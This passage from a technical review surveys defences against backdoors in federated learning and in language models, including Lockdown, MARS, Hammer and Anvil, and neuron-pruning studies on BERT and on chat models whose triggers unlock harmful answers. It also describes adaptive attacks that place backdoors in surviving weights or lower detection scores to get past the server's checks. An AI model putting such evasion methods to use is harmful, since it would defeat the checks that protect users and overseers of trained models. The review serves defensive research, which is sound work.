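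All these tests used centrally trained models. In federated averaging, the stored statistics come from the clients, so a malicious client could send values measured only on clean images. The statistics would also differ between honest clients with non-IID data, which could make an ordinary neuron look suspicious.

### Why a federated backdoor can be harder to see

A measure that identifies backdoor neurons in a centrally trained model may not work on a federated one. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the channel score based on spectral norms on two ResNet-9 models with BadNets backdoors, one trained centrally and one by federated averaging. Pruning by this score had removed most backdoors from centrally trained models without using any data. In the federated model, attack success fell to about 30% only after pruning had reduced clean accuracy by about 35 points. The channels'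 scores were much closer together than in the central model, so the backdoor channels did not stand out.

Huang and colleagues call this poison-coupling. They compared only one pair of models, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is. But it gives a reason to doubt that the centralised results above would carry over.

Their own method, Lockdown, limits which weights each client can train:

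1. Every client starts with the same randomly chosen quarter of the weights.
2. In each round, a client trains only the weights in its own subset.
3. The client then drops its smallest weights. At the start of the next round it adds back the same number, choosing those with the largest gradients, meaning those whose change would affect the error on its data most.
4. After the last round, the server keeps the weights that appear in the subsets of at least 20 of the 40 clients and sets the rest to zero.

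The last step resembles majority voting on neurons, but clients vote on single weights, so the server can remove part of a neuron and keep the rest. The server also applies a fixed quota instead of deleting until accuracy falls, so it doesn't need validation data. With four attackers among 40 clients, a backdoor weight survives only if at least 16 honest clients also keep it. However, Lockdown changes the whole training procedure, so a server can't use it to repair a finished model.

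Huang and colleagues tested Lockdown on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients and several data splits. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent.

| Data split | No defence | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 90.8 / 66.1 | 90.1 / 7.1 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.8$ | 89.2 / 74.7 | 88.0 / 3.9 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 88.8 / 86.4 | 86.1 / 3.4 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.2$ | 84.3 / 74.8 | 80.6 / 7.7 |

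The accuracy lost to the defence rose from 0.7 points on IID data to 3.7 points on the most skewed split. The attack was the same in every row, whereas in the FLAIN experiments it changed along with the data, so these results are clearer evidence that removal lowers accuracy more when data is skewed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to clients with different data agreeing on fewer weights, which leads the server to discard more useful ones. The attackers don't seem to be the cause, because Lockdown lowered accuracy by 3.4 points at $\alpha=0.5$ even without them.

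Lockdown also did better when attackers poisoned more of their data. At $\alpha=0.5$, attack success was 7.6% when 5% of the attackers' images carried the trigger and 3.3% when 80% did. Heavier poisoning makes the attackers' subsets differ more from the honest ones, so the backdoor weights are easier to outvote.

### Attackers who know which weights will survive

Huang and colleagues tried two attacks designed to defeat Lockdown. In one, the malicious clients kept their original subset of weights instead of updating it. The backdoor then succeeded on 63.5% of triggered images with IID data and 86.3% with non-IID data, almost as often as with no defence. Making clients exchange more weights in each round reduced these rates to 3.5% and 4.6%, but also lowered clean accuracy by a little over one point.

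In the other attack, the malicious clients knew which weights the server would keep at the end and put the backdoor there. It succeeded 44.7% of the time with IID data and 86.3% with non-IID data. The non-IID results match those of the first attack in every column, so one set may be a copying error. Huang and colleagues found no remedy but point out that an attacker would need to see the final selection or the honest clients' subsets. They did not test an attacker who guesses the selection by training on its own clean data.

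This pruning-aware attack on a federated method has published figures. The test is demanding because the attackers make the final selection, but the IID result alone shows that voting on weights does not stop a backdoor built from weights that honest clients also vote for.

### Scoring each client's model before averaging

The server can also look for backdoor neurons in each client's model before averaging, since averaging may hide them. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights alone to give each neuron a score called backdoor energy. This score closely resembles the channel score that failed on Huang and colleagues' federated model. The server uses it to reject whole client models instead of deleting neurons.

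For each model, the server lists the highest 5% of scores in every layer, then divides the models into two groups with similar lists. Different clients may have their backdoors in different neurons, so the server compares the lists by Wasserstein distance, which ignores the order of the values. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 5, 3, 2, 2 are 0.4 apart, while the first is 2.0 from a list of five ones. The server averages only the models in the lower-scoring group, or all of them if the two groups are nearly the same.

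In the tests, the server chose 20 of 100 clients in each round, four of them malicious, and the data was non-IID with $\alpha=0.9$. One attack, 3DFed, checks whether the server accepted its earlier updates and adapts. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 96.8% of the time without a defence and 9.9% with MARS, close to the 9.3% recorded when no client was malicious. Pruning the clients' models by a similar channel score reduced attack success to 7.6%, but clean accuracy was only 69.3%, compared with 85.1% under MARS. The scores were therefore much more useful for identifying malicious clients than for choosing neurons to delete.

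Wan and colleagues then let the attackers add a penalty that lowered the scores of their own models. A weak penalty made no difference, but a strong one pushed the malicious models' scores below the honest ones, so the server kept the malicious group. Attack success reached 100%, and clean accuracy fell to 10%.

Keeping the larger group instead of the lower-scoring one stopped this attack and brought attack success back to about 9%. But that rule needs an honest majority, whereas the original rule had worked even when 95% of the clients were malicious. MARS can therefore handle a malicious majority that doesn't know about the defense if it uses the original rule, or an informed minority if it keeps the larger group. The tests don't show that either version can handle an informed majority.

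### Leaving dormant neurons in place

MARS works only if the server can read each client's model. Homomorphic encryption may prevent this, since it lets the server combine updates without decrypting them. In March 2026, Mastour and colleagues described a detector that rejects inputs that make dormant neurons unusually active. It suits encrypted training because it needs only the finished global model. It also adds no work for clients during training.

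The detector caught 100% of triggered images, but the model's backdoor worked 99% of the time, which probably made the neurons' response to the trigger easy to see. A detector that rejected every image would also catch all the triggered ones, so this detector's practical value depends just as much on how many clean images it rejects.

The operator can correct a badly set detector threshold later, but a pruned neuron can be restored only if the server kept a copy. The detector leaves the backdoor in the model, however, so anyone who runs the model without the detector is exposed. A backdoor built entirely from active neurons would probably defeat both approaches, because it would have no dormant neurons to delete or watch.

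### Combining removal with filtering

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering and removal stop different attacks. They describe an attack by $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. A filter can easily detect updates far from the honest ones, while closer updates get through but change the model only slightly, so the server can remove the backdoor later without much damage.

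Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$, and a removal method stops every attack with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. To evade both, an attack needs a $\delta$ between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, which is impossible if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences meet this condition.

They tested the idea against an attacker who knows the server's rule and its settings, and sees all the honest updates before submitting its own. Against Krum, for example, the attacker starts with the update it wants and moves it towards the honest average just far enough for Krum to select it. To remove the backdoor, the server fine-tuned the global model on 2,000 clean images, limiting the size of each training step. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, a single attacker achieved 97.3% attack success against Krum alone and 87.5% against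 fine-tuning alone.

The table shows the three pairs that performed best when eight of the 20 clients were malicious. The Multi-Metrics filter combines three measures of distance between models. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

| Filter used with fine-tuning | IID | Non-IID, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 74.9 / 13.7 | 70.1 / 12.6 |
| Krum | 76.0 / 26.9 | 73.3 / 19.9 |
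| Multi-Metrics | 79.6 / 35.5 | 74.3 / 37.9 |

Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations undefeated, but they count any attack success rate below 50% as safe. With Multi-Metrics, the model still gave more than a third of triggered images the attacker's label. The defended models were also five to ten percentage points less accurate on IID data than an undefended model with eight attackers, which reached 84.6%. Two attackers were enough to defeat fine-tuning paired with the median-of-means rule, which limits the influence of extreme updates.

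The results still support combining the two kinds of defence. Krum and fine-tuning each failed against one attacker, yet together they kept eight attackers to 26.9%. It is less clear how far this applies to pruning, because Fenaux and colleagues used only fine-tuning for removal. They argue that a 2020 defence combining fine-tuning and pruning, apparently the procedure of Wu and colleagues, would fail. Their reason is that both parts are forms of removal, which an attacker can overcome by scaling up its updates. But the attackers in the 2020 experiments did scale their updates, and pruning with weight adjustment still removed many of the backdoors. Those attackers did not know the honest updates, so a stronger attacker might succeed, but Fenaux and colleagues did not test this.

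The theory may also fit fine-tuning better than pruning. It describes an update by its distance from the honest ones, but whether pruning works depends on which neurons the update changes. A small update to neurons that the model needs for clean images could pass the filter and survive pruning, even though the theory assumes that removal will work at low $\delta$.

Fenaux and colleagues also propose an attack on MARS. The attacker would spread the backdoor over more weights and train its model so that its scores match those of honest models. They describe the training objective but report no results for the attack.

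### Pruning backdoored language models

Researchers have also tried pruning on language models, though the two studies here used single models rather than federated ones. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) trained BERT, an older model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They pruned its attention heads, the components that determine which other words affect how the model processes each word. They tested six ways of choosing the heads, such as by the size of their gradients on clean data or by reinforcement learning, and stopped pruning when accuracy fell below 85%.

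The triggers were a rare sentence structure and a literary style, such as that of the Bible. The table shows how often the model labelled negative reviews with the trigger as positive.

| Defence | Sentence structure | Literary style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning strategy | 31.7% (gradients) | 28.1% (reinforcement learning) |

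Pruning did only slightly better than raising the learning rate, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% in all these cases. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the backdoor, because rewriting a review in biblical style could also confuse a model without a backdoor. Even so, Chapagain and colleagues provide little evidence that removing the least important heads removes a backdoor.

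In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026), Li, Han and colleagues got much better results by looking for neurons that respond to a trigger. They studied chat models that normally refuse harmful requests but answer them when the trigger is present. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method first searches for a short string with the same effect. It starts with three exclamation marks and swaps in other word fragments until the model handles harmful requests much as it handles ordinary ones.

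The defender then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the string with its average on ordinary and harmful requests without it. The method selects neurons whose activation rises sharply, or in some layers changes sign, and multiplies their weights by a small factor. On average, it altered about 0.1% of the neurons.

Across five models and four attacks, average attack success fell from 65.2% to 2.9% when Li and colleagues tested with the strings they had found, and to 2.5% with the attackers' original triggers. The second figure matters more because such searches can also find strings that make an unbackdoored model misbehave. A pruning method designed for compression left attack success at 29.9%. On a much larger, 70-billion-parameter model, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

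Reducing the selected neurons' weights almost to zero kept attack success low but badly damaged the model's coding and conversation, so at least some of these neurons were also needed for ordinary tasks. After this test, Li and colleagues recommend scaling the weights by a factor of 0.1, although their list of settings gives 0.01.

A federated server with suitable prompts could run a similar search on the finished global model without asking clients for rankings. Li and colleagues used 50 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts and did not need the original training data. However, their attackers could do nothing more after publishing the model. In federated learning, malicious clients could train the backdoor back in if the server resumed training.
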